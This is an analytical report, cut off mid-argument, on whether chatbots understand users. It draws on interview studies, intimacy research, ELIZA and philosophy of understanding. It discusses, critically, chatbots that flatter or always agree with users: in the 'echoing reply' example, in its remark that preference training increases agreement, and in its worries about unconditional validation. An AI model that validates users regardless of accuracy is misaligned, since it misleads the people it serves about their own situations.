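# What it means for an AI system to understand a person, and how responding well differs from comprehending

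## What people mean when they say a machine understands them

A chatbot is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. The best-known current ones, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. People use them for schoolwork and coding, and also to talk about their parents, marriages and moods. The main purpose of companion chatbots is a continuing social or emotional relationship with the user. Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, cites nationally representative American figures in which 12% of adolescents reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice.

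Many users say that their chatbot understands them. People said the same of ELIZA, a far simpler program from the 1960s that imitated a therapist. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what would make the claim true. Some think that responding well to a person is the same as understanding them. Others think that understanding requires an accurate model of the person, or a grasp of their reasons from that person's point of view. Others think that only someone who can resist you can understand you. The disagreement is clearest over a system that never challenges its user or offers an interpretation the user did not supply. Whether such a system can understand anyone depends partly on what "understand" means, and people mean several things by the word when they apply it to chatbots.

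### What users describe

"Why does a robot understand me more than my friends and family?" a teenager asked on Reddit. The poster kept personal experiences from the people around them and told a chatbot instead. Another teenager, who had gone to ChatGPT and Gemini for comfort many times, felt appreciated but then had second thoughts because it "felt like I was just talking to a mirror." Zhu found both remarks among 11,083 posts about AI that appeared on the forum r/teenagers between January 2023 and July 2026. Posts mainly about companionship are a small part of what teenagers there write about AI, and the odds that a post was one of them fell by about 13% a year. Because the study used existing posts, Zhu could not ask the first teenager what the chatbot had done that seemed like understanding.

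Three groups of researchers who published in the autumn of 2026 interviewed chatbot users, so they could ask what people mean when they say a machine understands them. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, interviewed 21 American chatbot users. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. These interviews lasted 66 minutes on average, and 12 participants also reviewed their chat histories and annotated the moments that had mattered. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, built a chatbot for talking through everyday emotional events, recruited 24 adults to use it for 14 days, and interviewed the 19 who finished.

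These samples are small and skewed. Cao and colleagues admitted only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot, and Chen and Hiniker's participants had developed romantic feelings for one, so people who find chatbots obtuse were unlikely to be included. The interviews are good evidence of what people mean when they say a machine understands them, but they don't show how many people would say it. Cao and colleagues interviewed people between June and August 2025, so the chatbots they discussed are more than a year old.

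Cao and colleagues' participants reasoned that nobody can observe understanding directly, so they looked for signs of it. They said a chatbot understood them when it went beyond repeating what they had typed and worked through their situation in some depth. Other signs were bringing up details from earlier conversations, asking a good follow-up question, and naming a feeling they had not stated. Similarly, 14 of Quan and colleagues' 19 participants described occasions when the chatbot inferred a feeling or its cause although they had used no emotion words. One liked that it went "straight from my description to dissecting what was going on inside me." Fourteen also valued clarifying questions. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a 23-year-old woman who talks to Claude and Gemini, said she needed someone to "understand me without my having to spell everything out."

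People do not seem to feel understood by a machine just because it expresses sympathy. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), on chatbots that conduct research interviews, concludes that the chatbot has to show that it took in what the person said, and that displays of feeling without this come across as a giveaway.

More surprisingly, people can credit a chatbot with understanding while denying that it cares. Cao and colleagues sorted their participants' ideas of empathy into five components: understanding, resonating (feeling what the other feels), caring, expressing and helping. Almost all the participants called a chatbot's empathy a programmed imitation of human empathy, and most thought a chatbot could not resonate or care, yet they still credited it with understanding. One said that a chatbot was "just understanding on a theoretical level" and could not have the experience itself.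 This position is consistent, because a person can understand someone without caring about them, as a competent swindler does with a victim.

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants stopped talking to her AI companion for a while because she could not decide whether he liked her or had merely been built that way.

### Five things the word can mean

A user who says "it understands me" may mean that the chatbot follows her words, knows facts about her, grasps why she acts as she does, or is on her side. She may also mean only that she feels less alone. In a good conversation all five occur together and nobody needs to distinguish them, but when something goes wrong, some can be present without the others.

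One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study was angry with her companion chatbot and told it she was going to bed, goodnight. It answered "Goodnight," which made her angrier. The chatbot had followed her words but missed what she meant by them. A man in the same study stopped telling his companion about his quarrels with his mother because it kept losing track, and he would have had to explain the whole history again. His complaint was about facts, whereas a participant in Quan and colleagues' study credited the chatbot with understanding why she felt as she did when she praised it for identifying "what was responsible" for an emotion she could not name.

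People may also mean that the machine is on their side. A man of 20, tired of a therapist who kept giving advice and asking whether he had tried it, told Chen and Hiniker, "I just wanted someone to listen and say, 'I get you.'" He wanted an ally, and someone can be an ally without analysing anything. Another participant said her companion's reassurances had helped with her worries, but she could not tell whether they were right or "just the answer I wanted to hear." *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports experimental evidence that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness for the moment about as well as talking to another person does. It attributes this mainly to feeling heard rather than to the chatbot's conversational skill.

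A user who says a chatbot understands her could mean several things, and different facts would make each one true. If she means that it knows facts about her, such as that she has a sister, one can check what it has stored. If she means that she feels less alone, only she can say whether that is so. If she means that it grasps why she acts as she does, she and the chatbot could both be wrong, even if the conversation is pleasant.

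Quan and colleagues have some data on that gap from 1,093 conversations. Before and after each one, their system estimated how pleasant, how agitated and how much in control the participant felt, and the participant rated the same three things without seeing the estimates. Participants also rated how well the chatbot had understood them, on average 5.45 out of 7. These ratings had little relation to the size of the system's errors in estimating mood. The test is narrow, because estimating someone's mood is very different from grasping their reasons, and because participants were judging the conversation rather than the estimates. When they corrected the chatbot, they often corrected its understanding of the context or of the help they wanted. One objected to "the wrong suggestion." Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who feel understood have been understood accurately.

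Users also disagree about whether a chatbot that understands them would ever contradict them. The man who wanted to hear "I get you" plainly did not want a debate. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants preferred AI to people because it "is always positive." But Cao and colleagues' participants counted challenging a person's opinions, when appropriate, as part of empathy, though they classed it as helping rather than understanding. And *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares posts by parents and teenagers, quotes one poster as saying of a chatbot that "it's not always agreeing with me, but it listens."

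### How a chatbot comes to produce a personal reply

To train a language model, a company starts with a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It adjusts the weights until the network predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in an enormous quantity of text. People then compare answers to the same message, and the company trains a second model to predict which answers they prefer. It adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly, which also makes the language model more likely to agree with users. After that the weights normally stay fixed, even during a heartfelt conversation.

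The reply is personal because of the text that the model receives. At every turn, the surrounding software combines the company's instructions, the conversation so far and, in many products, notes about the user from earlier sessions. The model generates a reply from this text, token by token, and at the next turn it receives a slightly longer text. If the user mentioned her sister ten messages ago, the mention can affect the reply because it is still in the text.

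The notes can be short, as they were in Quan and colleagues' system. After each evening session, a second model summarized the participant's recurring themes, recent corrections, misjudged emotions, the results of earlier advice and the last four days of context in at most 150 words. The next day, the system had only this summary, a profile from an introductory interview and one sample event with the participant's own ratings to work from.

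Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, think that users see this adaptation correctly but are wrong about where it comes from. They distinguish two kinds of change. Constitutive change alters whatever does the processing, as experience alters a nervous system. Configurative change edits something outside it, such as a file, which anyone with access can read, rewrite or delete. A long relationship with a companion chatbot changes the user constitutively but changes only the chatbot's files. Engineers can train a small set of extra weights for each user, but this is rare in deployed products. Even when a companion seems to send a good-morning message unprompted, a scheduling program has instructed the model to write it. Fabes and colleagues predict that a user who opened a second session with the same companion, with the same name and personality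 but none of the shared history, would feel that she had met somebody else.

They also list five moves that do much to make a person feel understood: naming the user's emotion, restating her position a little more clearly, telling her that her reaction makes sense, referring to something she said before, and matching her vocabulary and tone. None of these requires the system to feel anything. A designer can turn most of them off with a few lines of instruction, and users will then find the chatbot cold. According to Fabes and colleagues, though, the underlying model still detects signs of distress from word choice, hedging and abruptness just as well. If they are right, a user could stop feeling understood even though the system detects as much about her as before.

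Fabes and colleagues offer an argument from engineering, and they concede that little research has tested it directly. Their argument is a reason to doubt that a chatbot misses its user between conversations or grows fond of her over the months, but it has much less bearing on whether the chatbot understands her. A doctor who rereads a patient's notes before every appointment also relies on an editable file, and she may understand the patient very well, depending on what she can do with the notes.

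### Make-believe

Some philosophers doubt that users mean it literally when they say a chatbot understands them. On the fictionalist reading, a person who confides in a chatbot is taking part in a make-believe, like a reader who worries about a character in a novel. "It understands me" is then true only within the make-believe, as "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true only within the stories, though the comfort the person feels is real. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) applies the idea to the chatbot's words, which he takes to be literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful. On his view, we can learn things from a chatbot by playing along as though it were telling us something.

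The fictionalist reading has the merit of not treating millions of people as deluded, and some users describe themselves in nearly these terms. One participant in Cao and colleagues' study said that with AI you get to "fake yourself into believing that they really do have empathy" because it is more comforting. The philosopher Roberts, quoted in Neuroscience News, says fictionalism also explains why people have few qualms about rebooting a chatbot or wiping its memory.

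Evidence from teenagers is difficult for his view to explain. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts by writers whom a language model had classified as probably aged 13 to 17. One poster knew the chatbot was not real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another regarded a character as dead after a software update. A fictionalist can fairly reply that people cry over novels too, which accounts for the grief, but few readers feel guilty about pursuing a classmate because it might hurt a character in a novel.

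Users can also stop treating the relationship as make-believe. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that when he felt low he began to think his companion was a real person, and 4 of the 16 wondered or firmly believed that the relationship might carry over into a shared reality, in this life or the next. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, accept that fictionalism helps explain how people deal with chatbots, but deny that it resolves the ethical concerns, which include emotional dependency, exploitation, loss of autonomy and delusion. That seems right, because someone can come to depend on a story while knowing it is fiction. It is also unclear that companies are inviting users to pretend. In remarks reported by the Harvard Gazette (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz said that empathy as a design feature lulls users into thinking the chatbot understands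 them.

Most of Cao and colleagues' participants regarded the chatbot's caring as a performance, but they took its understanding to be real, though limited. Make-believe fits their attitude to the caring well, but it also has difficulty accounting for their belief that the chatbot understands. They may be mistaken about what it understands, but they do not seem to be pretending.

### Terms, and an example

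This report distinguishes responsiveness, comprehension and felt understanding. Responsiveness is replying in a way that fits what a person has just said, wants or feels, and that the person takes as attentive. Comprehension is correctly grasping what the person means, why they think and act as they do, and what would be different if their situation changed. The last requirement is demanding, since someone who comprehends why a friend is angry must be able to say roughly what would make the anger pass. Felt understanding is the person's own sense of being understood, whether or not it is accurate.

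Accommodation means adjusting tone, framing or conclusions to suit the other person. Much of it is harmless, as when a nurse uses plainer words with a frightened patient. Reframing means offering an interpretation of the person's situation that differs from their own. Resistance means holding to an interpretation or judgement that the person did not supply and may not welcome.

In a constructed example, a user tells a chatbot that her sister forgot her birthday and that she is going to stop speaking to her sister. The chatbot's stored notes include her remark from the spring that she had driven four hours to her sister's birthday dinner. The chatbot might give any of the following four replies.

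In the echoing reply, the system tells her that being forgotten by her sister must hurt a great deal, and that it makes sense not to want to speak to her sister. The reply is responsive and goes along with both her tone and her conclusion, but it adds nothing she had not already said.

The reply that uses memory says that it must sting more after she drove four hours for her sister's birthday. The detail is accurate and well chosen. The software might understand why this lapse hurts this woman, or it might have retrieved a note because the note contained the words "sister" and "birthday."

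In the explaining reply, the chatbot says that siblings often keep track of who makes an effort for whom, so a missed birthday can reopen an old question about who mattered more in the family. Unlike the echo, this reply gives her a reason for her reaction, and the reason may be right, but the chatbot could send the same words to anyone with a sister.

The reframing reply asks whether the user's sister has gone quiet with other people too, and suggests that she may have been silent on the user's birthday because she is struggling, not because she doesn't care. This departs from the user's account, and it could be quite wrong, since the chatbot knows the sister only through someone who is angry with her. Offering this suggestion is not yet resistance. If the user replies that her sister is simply selfish, the chatbot resists her only if it gives its reasons for keeping the suggestion open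 instead of dropping it.

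## The view that to be responded to well is to be understood

The echoing reply adds nothing to what the woman whose sister forgot her birthday has already said, yet it may be the reply she most wants. Suppose she reads it and feels that somebody has finally understood. On one view, that is enough, because to be understood is to be responded to well. A chatbot that responds well to her therefore understands her in the only sense that matters.

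The case for this view starts with how people judge whether a friend understands them, which is by the same kinds of signs that users look for in a chatbot. A woman who says "my brother understands me" is relying on a history of fitting replies. If he responded in just the right way for forty years, it would be strange to insist that he might never have understood her, and even stranger to think she had missed anything.

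Psychological research on close relationships also supports the view, since many of the benefits of being understood seem to depend on feeling understood. But the psychologists who did this research were explaining closeness between people, and few of them would say that understanding someone is only a matter of responding well.

### How a conversation brings people closer

In 1988 the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed the interpersonal process model of intimacy. The process begins when a speaker discloses a personal fact, thought or feeling. The listener responds, perhaps by showing emotion or disclosing something in return. The speaker feels closer to the listener if she interprets the response as showing understanding, validation and caring.

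*Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) defines these terms. A response shows understanding if it accurately captures the speaker's needs, feelings and situation. It shows validation if it confirms that she is accepted and valued, and caring if it shows affection and concern. Both people's needs and motives affect how they behave and how they interpret each other's behavior. Over many exchanges, the speaker forms a general sense of how close the relationship is.

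Reis and Shaver thought the speaker's interpretation of the listener's response mattered more for intimacy than the response itself or what she had disclosed. Suppose the woman tells a friend about the birthday, and the friend says, "She did this last year too." The woman may hear sympathy, or she may hear a reproach for putting up with it. The friend's intention is the same either way, but the two will become closer only if the woman hears sympathy.

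The listener's thoughts can affect the speaker only through what she notices and how she interprets it. Reis (2007), in *The ripening of relationship science*, compares this with research on social support, which finds that people's belief that support is available predicts their well-being better than objective measures of the support they receive. In his words, "feeling supported is more important than being supported." He also describes a study of married couples in which one spouse's high regard contributed to the other's happiness only to the extent that the other felt highly regarded. A husband's admiration would do little for his wife's happiness if he never let her see it, and an insecure wife may overlook admiration that her husband does show.

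In Reis's account, the listener's real attitude still matters, because actual support helps to produce the perception of support and most people are fairly accurate about how others feel about them. Between people, a reply usually fits because the listener has understood something. Reis's model does not establish that this is also true of a machine.

Laurenceau and colleagues tested the model with diaries. In the larger of their two studies, 89 students recorded 3,955 one-to-one interactions over two weeks. After each one they rated how much each person had disclosed, how far they had felt understood, accepted and cared for, and how close they had felt. Disclosure by either person predicted closeness, and perceived responsiveness accounted for part of the effect. Controlling for it reduced the coefficient for the students' own disclosure from 0.31 to 0.22 and the one for the other person's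 disclosure from 0.40 to 0.32. Disclosing feelings predicted closeness, but disclosing facts did not.

This is decent support for the model, but most of the association between disclosure and closeness remained. In the smaller study, which asked only about feeling accepted, the coefficients fell by just 0.02. The diaries also can't show whether accurate understanding matters, because all the ratings came from one of the two people and nobody asked the other what he or she had understood.

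The students' ratings of feeling understood and feeling accepted correlated at 0.81, so the students hardly distinguished the two. If chatbot users are similar, they may feel understood when a reply only expresses acceptance.

### What feeling understood does for people

*Toward understanding understanding* (Reis, Lemay and Finkenauer, 2017) reviews research on what leads people to feel understood. It concludes that feeling understood is important for relationships and well-being, but is only modestly related to actually being understood. *On Creating Deeper Relationship Bonds* (Auger, Thai and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 945 participants in which feeling understood made a relationship more central to people's idea of who they are. In two of the studies, the researchers could separate this effect from those of acceptance and caring. *The neural bases of feeling understood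 and not understood* (Morelli, Torre and Eisenberger) reports a brain-imaging experiment in which feeling understood activated regions that earlier research had linked to reward and social connection.

*You just don't get it* (2022) links feeling misunderstood to greater stress, lower life satisfaction and a less healthy pattern of the stress hormone cortisol, and suggests that not feeling misunderstood may matter more than feeling understood. If so, a chatbot that seldom contradicts anyone has an advantage, since disagreement is a common cause of feeling misunderstood.

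All this supports the claim that much of the good of being understood comes with feeling understood. It does not show that being understood is only a matter of feeling understood, and the Reis–Shaver model is an awkward basis for saying so. In that model, the speaker judges that the response has accurately captured her needs, feelings and situation. She could be wrong, which would be impossible if being understood were only judging that one is understood. *Understanding in close relationships* (2011), a review, avoids the problem by distinguishing understanding as knowledge from understanding as responsiveness. It finds that people need to know others and be known by them, and also need others to respond to their needs.

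### The argument for empathic AI

*In praise of empathic AI* (2024) argues that machines might usefully express empathy. Its four authors, including Inzlicht and Cameron, had previously disagreed about whether empathy is a good thing. They focus on how a language model's expressions of empathy make people feel, and set aside whether it can really empathize. They argue that expressions of empathy can leave people feeling that someone is concerned for them and understands them, and that if AI helps more people to feel this way, it could improve human welfare.

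They think machines could help because human empathy is unreliable. People tire of empathizing and avoid empathizing with strangers. They empathize more readily with their own ethnic or religious group, and they sometimes treat others unfairly to benefit the person they feel for. ChatGPT showed none of these tendencies in the authors' own tests, which used prompts based on classic psychology experiments. They also cite research in which people told a virtual agent more than they would a person, because they worried less about being judged, and felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person.

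The evidence is thin in places, as the authors partly acknowledge. Their own trials were informal, and in the study they cite to show that ChatGPT has a good bedside manner, health professionals rated its answers to patients, but nobody asked the patients. The authors say researchers should now ask the recipients.

They also concede that empathic AI has serious pitfalls. Companies that conceal the source of the empathy would be dishonest. Even with full disclosure, recipients may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort for them in particular, which a tireless and impartial system doesn't do. People who get used to such a system may find their friends' limited empathy disappointing and end up lonelier. They may also let the system comfort others for them and get worse at it themselves, or become easier for the system's makers to manipulate.

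The paper's last concern is that unconditional empathy could encourage self-indulgent or harmful behaviour, for example by validating someone's wish to exploit people close to them. The paper argues that constructive empathy requires moral discernment. This is a large concession, because it means a response can feel good to the recipient without being a good one. For example, the echoing reply might comfort the woman tonight but also contribute to her losing her sister.

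The Reis–Shaver model allows for this. Validating the woman means accepting her as a person, not agreeing with her every conclusion, so a friend could validate her and still tell her that cutting off her sister would be a mistake. But the model doesn't require the friend to say so. A listener who never challenges her can count as fully responsive, as long as she takes the replies in the right way.

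In *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, Landes and Everett object to the whole approach. They call AI empathy fake because current systems neither understand nor share people's feelings, but their main ethical objection is that treating empathy as a means to an end devalues it. Empathy becomes a design problem for technology companies, and then something they can sell. This objection is unlikely to persuade someone who is miserable at two in the morning and has nobody to call. It has more force when a hospital has a chatbot talk to patients in place of a nurse, because the patients lose human contact they would otherwise have had. The welfare argument is therefore strongest when people would otherwise get no comfort.

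### A program that only reflects

The American psychologist Carl Rogers, who founded client-centred therapy, wanted therapists to withhold advice and instead restate what clients had expressed, especially the feeling in it. If a client said that she dreaded Sundays at her mother's, the therapist might answer that she felt trapped there. Nichols, who writes about listening, says that people get a reassuring sense of being understood when feelings they had not expressed "come back clarified." Rogers also used these restatements to test his understanding. The client could correct the therapist by saying that she felt invisible rather than trapped.

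Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA to imitate a therapist of this kind. In his 1966 paper *ELIZA*, he explains that a psychiatric interview suited the program because the psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient says she went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats," she assumes he has a reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats.

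Weizenbaum traces how ELIZA handles the sentence "You are very helpful." It scans the sentence from left to right for keywords (its largest dictionary at the time held about 50) and finds "you." As it scans, it swaps first-person and second-person pronouns, producing "I are very helpful." It then tries the patterns listed under "you" in order. One requires the words "I remind you of," so it doesn't match. The next requires "I are," with anything or nothing on either side, and it matches. ELIZA takes the words after "I are," puts them into a template that begins "What makes you think I am," and types "What makes you think I am very helpful."

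The program would have treated "very purple" the same way. The next time the same pattern fits, ELIZA uses the next template on the list, and after the last one it returns to the first.

Some of ELIZA's replies can seem perceptive. In "I know everybody laughed at me," both "I" and "everybody" are possible keywords. Weizenbaum suggests ranking "everybody" higher, because people who use such words are often thinking of a particular person or event. ELIZA can then ask, "Who in particular are you thinking of?" It's a good question, but the insight behind it came from Weizenbaum before the conversation began.

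ELIZA can even imitate the reply that uses memory. When "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program stores a reworded copy. If the woman typed "My sister forgot my birthday," it could store "Earlier you said your sister forgot your birthday" and reply with it some turns later, when she typed something without a keyword.

People's reactions to the program startled Weizenbaum. In his 1976 book, quoted in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), he recalls how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users' sense of intimacy persisted even after he explained how the program worked and told them it understood nothing. In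 a line Korducki quotes, he wrote that brief exposure to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people." He criticized artificial intelligence for the rest of his life.

These anecdotes don't establish that ELIZA's users felt understood, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. But Weizenbaum's 1966 paper offers an explanation of how a user could keep a "sense of being heard and understood." The user credits her conversational partner with background knowledge and insight, and so supplies the understanding herself. He adds that the impression of being understood may be illusory between people too.

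### Whether ELIZA understood anyone

Suppose some of ELIZA's users found its replies fitting and attentive, and felt understood. If understanding requires nothing more, ELIZA understood them. Hardly anyone will accept this about a program that cannot distinguish "helpful" from "purple," so the view seems to need a further condition.

A defender can reply that the view is about the good that people receive, not about the machine. If a user leaves the conversation calmer and less alone, that is a real benefit whatever was happening inside the computer. Inzlicht and colleagues make roughly this argument about current systems. If people really did still feel intimacy with Weizenbaum's program after he explained it to them, the benefit need not depend on a mistake about how the program works.

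This reply is consistent, but it no longer supports the user who means "it understands me" as a fact about the chatbot. It may also overstate how much of the good she receives. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, people often rate AI-written messages highly until they learn where the messages came from. The words haven't changed, so people apparently want something besides the words. Similarly, someone whose friends only pretend to like her gets many of the pleasures of friendship, but not everything she wanted from it.

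Defenders can also say that ELIZA responded well only briefly. It repeats its templates, and when it finds no keyword and has no stored reply to use, it makes remarks such as "Please go on." Once it has found a keyword, it also deletes everything after the next comma or full stop. Suppose the woman writes, "My sister forgot my birthday, but her son was in hospital that week." ELIZA finds "my" and deletes the clause about the hospital, so it would give the same reply whatever she wrote after the comma.

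This defence is better because it excludes ELIZA without appealing to feelings or inner experience. It requires replies that continue to fit as the person says more and her circumstances change. Current chatbots do far better than ELIZA by this standard, since a language model receives the words about the hospital along with the rest of the message. They can still fail it over weeks, as one companion chatbot did when it kept losing track of a man's quarrels with his mother.

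This view needs a standard for what counts as a fitting reply. If the user sets the standard, a system that agrees with everything she says could meet it indefinitely, even when she is wrong about her own motives. If replies must fit her actual situation, the nephew in hospital matters whether or not she sees why. The second standard is more plausible, but a defender who adopts it makes accuracy a condition of understanding, and can no longer say that it is enough for her to find the replies attentive.

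## The view that understanding is an accurate model of the person

If a reply has to fit the woman's actual situation, perhaps the reply is only evidence that someone understands her. On this view, understanding a person means having an accurate model of her and being able to use it. The model is whatever organised information one has about her, and it could be in a friend's memory or in a computer.

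The view accounts well for cases in which nobody replies. A historian can understand a general who died centuries ago, and a friend who guesses why the woman is upset may tactfully say nothing. It also explains remarks like "I thought I understood my brother, but I had him all wrong." The speaker would have misunderstood the brother even if the brother had found every reply attentive.

Philosophers of science make a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Henk de Regt argued that feeling that you understand something is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. Conspiracy theorists, for example, often feel that they understand events very well. De Regt was writing about the person trying to understand, but a chatbot user's feeling of being understood can't make a false model of them true either.

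### What-if questions

A model could contain many true statements about the woman and still be of little use. In *Understanding Why* (2015), the philosopher Alison Hills asks what it takes to understand why something is so, beyond believing the correct explanation. In her example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone believes on the word of a person she trusts that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. She can repeat this explanation with only a vague sense of how its two halves are connected. Hills thinks that understanding requires "cognitive control" over the connection, which includes being able to draw further conclusions from it. Someone who has only memorised the explanation cannot work out the answers to what-if questions, such as whether it would still be right to give if the money went to people who were already comfortable.

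Stephen Grimm, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, thinks understanding requires this ability because what we understand is how things depend on one another. He pictures these dependencies as arrows on a map. To understand the map, a person must be able to anticipate how changing one item would change some of the others and leave the rest as they were. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before and predict which parts a fault will affect.

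The same test works for people. Suppose the woman said nothing when her manager gave her project to a colleague, and two of her friends agree that she kept quiet to avoid a row. One thinks she dreads conflict with anybody, and the other thinks she feels indebted to this manager, who hired her when nobody else would. Both beliefs explain her silence, but they lead to different predictions about what she would have done in a new job, under a manager she owed nothing. The first friend should predict silence and the second a complaint, so at most one of them understands why she kept quiet.

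If her sister had called a day late, would the woman still have stopped speaking to her? Perhaps not, if she was hurt because she thought her sister had forgotten she existed. But if she was tired of being the one who makes the effort, and remembered the four-hour drive, a late call might have been one more grievance.

Philosophers disagree about how deep an explanation must go. Bradford Skow argues that someone who knows that acid turned a strip of litmus paper red may still not understand the change, since she may have no idea how acid produces it. Grimm replies that such a strict standard would rule out most everyday understanding. People understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, though few of them know the chemistry. Grimm's reply seems right about people too, and on this view understanding a person comes in degrees. A friend can understand the woman's anger fairly well without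 knowing how it began in childhood, though someone who did know could probably answer more what-if questions.

There is also a dispute about whether these abilities are of a special kind. Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions require the same kind of abilities as ordinary knowledge, rather than practical know-how. This dispute matters little for chatbots, because both sides agree that anyone who understands has these abilities.

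A more important question is whether a model has to be acquired in the right way to count as understanding. A language model learned about people by predicting text, which is an unusual way to learn about them. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, argues that we should judge whether someone knows something by how she formed the belief, but whether she understands it by what she has achieved. If so, a chatbot's training does not disqualify it. Others, including Duncan Pritchard, deny that someone can come to understand an event from a made-up story that happens to be true. A chatbot that guessed the woman's motive from a stereotype and happened to be right would be in much the same position. In practice, what-if questions help detect such guesses as well, since a lucky guess is unlikely to produce a long run of correct answers.

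### What a model of a person contains

Hills was writing about explanations in general. Defenders of this view can find an account of what people store about one another in Newen's *Understanding others* (2015). Newen thinks earlier theories neglected how much we rely on knowledge of particular people. In his example, a father sees his son take a glass in the kitchen. General psychology suggests the boy is thirsty. But the father knows his son drinks only from the bottle at home and uses glasses to practise magic tricks, so he expects a trick.

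In his person model theory, Newen defines a person model as a set of features that someone groups in memory as belonging to one person or one type of person. He distinguishes two kinds. A person schema is implicit and comes mainly from seeing and dealing with someone. It includes her face, voice, posture and way of moving, and it lets us recognise her and judge her mood without being able to say how. A person image is explicit and may include her name, her biography, stories about her, and her mental and physical dispositions.

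People also have models of groups, such as doctors, managers or homeless people, which they apply to individuals they hardly know. These models can be badly wrong. Newen cites research in which police officers and judges, as well as laypeople, held rape victims responsible for the assault because of their revealing clothes.

A chatbot that communicates only in text never sees the woman wince, so it lacks access to most of what Newen calls a schema, though it can pick up something from her phrasing. It could have something closer to a person image. This may not be a great handicap for questions about her reasons, since we come to understand people we know only through letters, mostly from what they tell us.

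Newen's theory alone does not provide everything the view needs. He allows that a person model may be very sparse, and says that it becomes a theory of the person only as we learn more and connect what we know. He also cites a brain-imaging experiment by Hassabis and colleagues, in which participants learned about four characters, each high or low in agreeableness and in extroversion, and predicted what each would do. The participants relied mainly on these traits, and patterns of activity at the front of the brain differed according to which character they were imagining. The result suggests that people keep separate models of individuals. But knowing only two traits would hardly let anyone predict whether the woman would accept a late phone call. Understanding her in Hills's sense requires a model whose parts are connected well enough to answer that question.

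In *What It Pays to Know About a Close Other*, the psychologists Friesen and Kammrath studied something close to this in friendships. They looked at a person's characteristic reactions to particular situations, which they call if-then profiles. Pairs of friends rated 72 descriptions of potentially annoying behaviour for how much each would bother them and how much it would bother the friend. People who knew their friend's triggers accurately tended to have friendships with less conflict and more depth.

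The pairs had been friends for more than four years on average, but some still had little insight into each other, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is “If-Then” Insight the Key to Lasting Friendship?* The study can't show that accuracy reduced the conflict, because friends who get on well may tell each other more about what annoys them. Still, it gives some reason to think that accurate knowledge of a person matters to a relationship, and that time together does not guarantee such knowledge.

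### Sotala's argument

It is hard to tell from a conversation whether a chatbot has an accurate model of anyone. Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, thinks it is good evidence when a chatbot makes a fitting connection that the person hasn't mentioned. In *You can validly be seen and validated by a chatbot*, he describes telling Claude about an idea for an essay. He wanted to distinguish calmly recognising that something is bad from having an extra emotional reaction to it, for example being careful near a hot stove versus being too anxious to approach one. Claude compared this to "emotional fusion," a concept from Acceptance and Commitment Therapy. Sotala had not mentioned the therapy or been thinking in its terms, but he had made the same connection in at least two earlier essays.

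He thinks the evidence is stronger when the chatbot makes a connection that the user has never considered and at once sees to be right. One can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. The user describes some ideas to the chatbot.
2. The chatbot brings up a further idea that she had not mentioned or thought of, and she immediately sees that it belongs with hers.
3. If the chatbot had latched on to different ideas from hers, it would probably not have produced a connection that she recognised as right.
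4. So her recognition is strong evidence that the chatbot has located the ideas she meant.

The argument doesn't require the chatbot to be conscious. Sotala compares the situation to two people describing a landscape. They might be talking about different places with similar landmarks, but if one mentions a path the other had never noticed, and the other goes back and finds it, they are probably talking about the same place.

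He extends the argument to feelings. Someone might describe a difficult situation and her reaction to it, and the listener might correctly guess a worry she hasn't mentioned. He thinks this shows that the listener has a model of how she in particular thinks and what she cares about. He also thinks the correct guess can reassure her that her feelings make sense, since a machine trained on human writing would have been unlikely to anticipate them if nobody else had ever felt the same.

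The steps in this argument are plausible, and it explains why a detailed and unexpected reply impresses people more than "that must be hard." But the argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is not always true.

### When the connection would fit anyone

The user's recognition is weaker evidence that the chatbot understood her the more often she would accept a connection from a chatbot that had misunderstood her. Suppose, for illustration, that she accepts 90% of the suggestions it makes when it has located her idea and 10% of those it makes when it hasn't. Her acceptance then multiplies the odds that it has located her idea by nine. If she instead accepts 80% of the suggestions it makes when it hasn't, the odds rise by only an eighth. The third premise can fail in this way if the suggestion is so general that it fits nearly everyone, or if the user agrees with whatever the chatbot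 offers.

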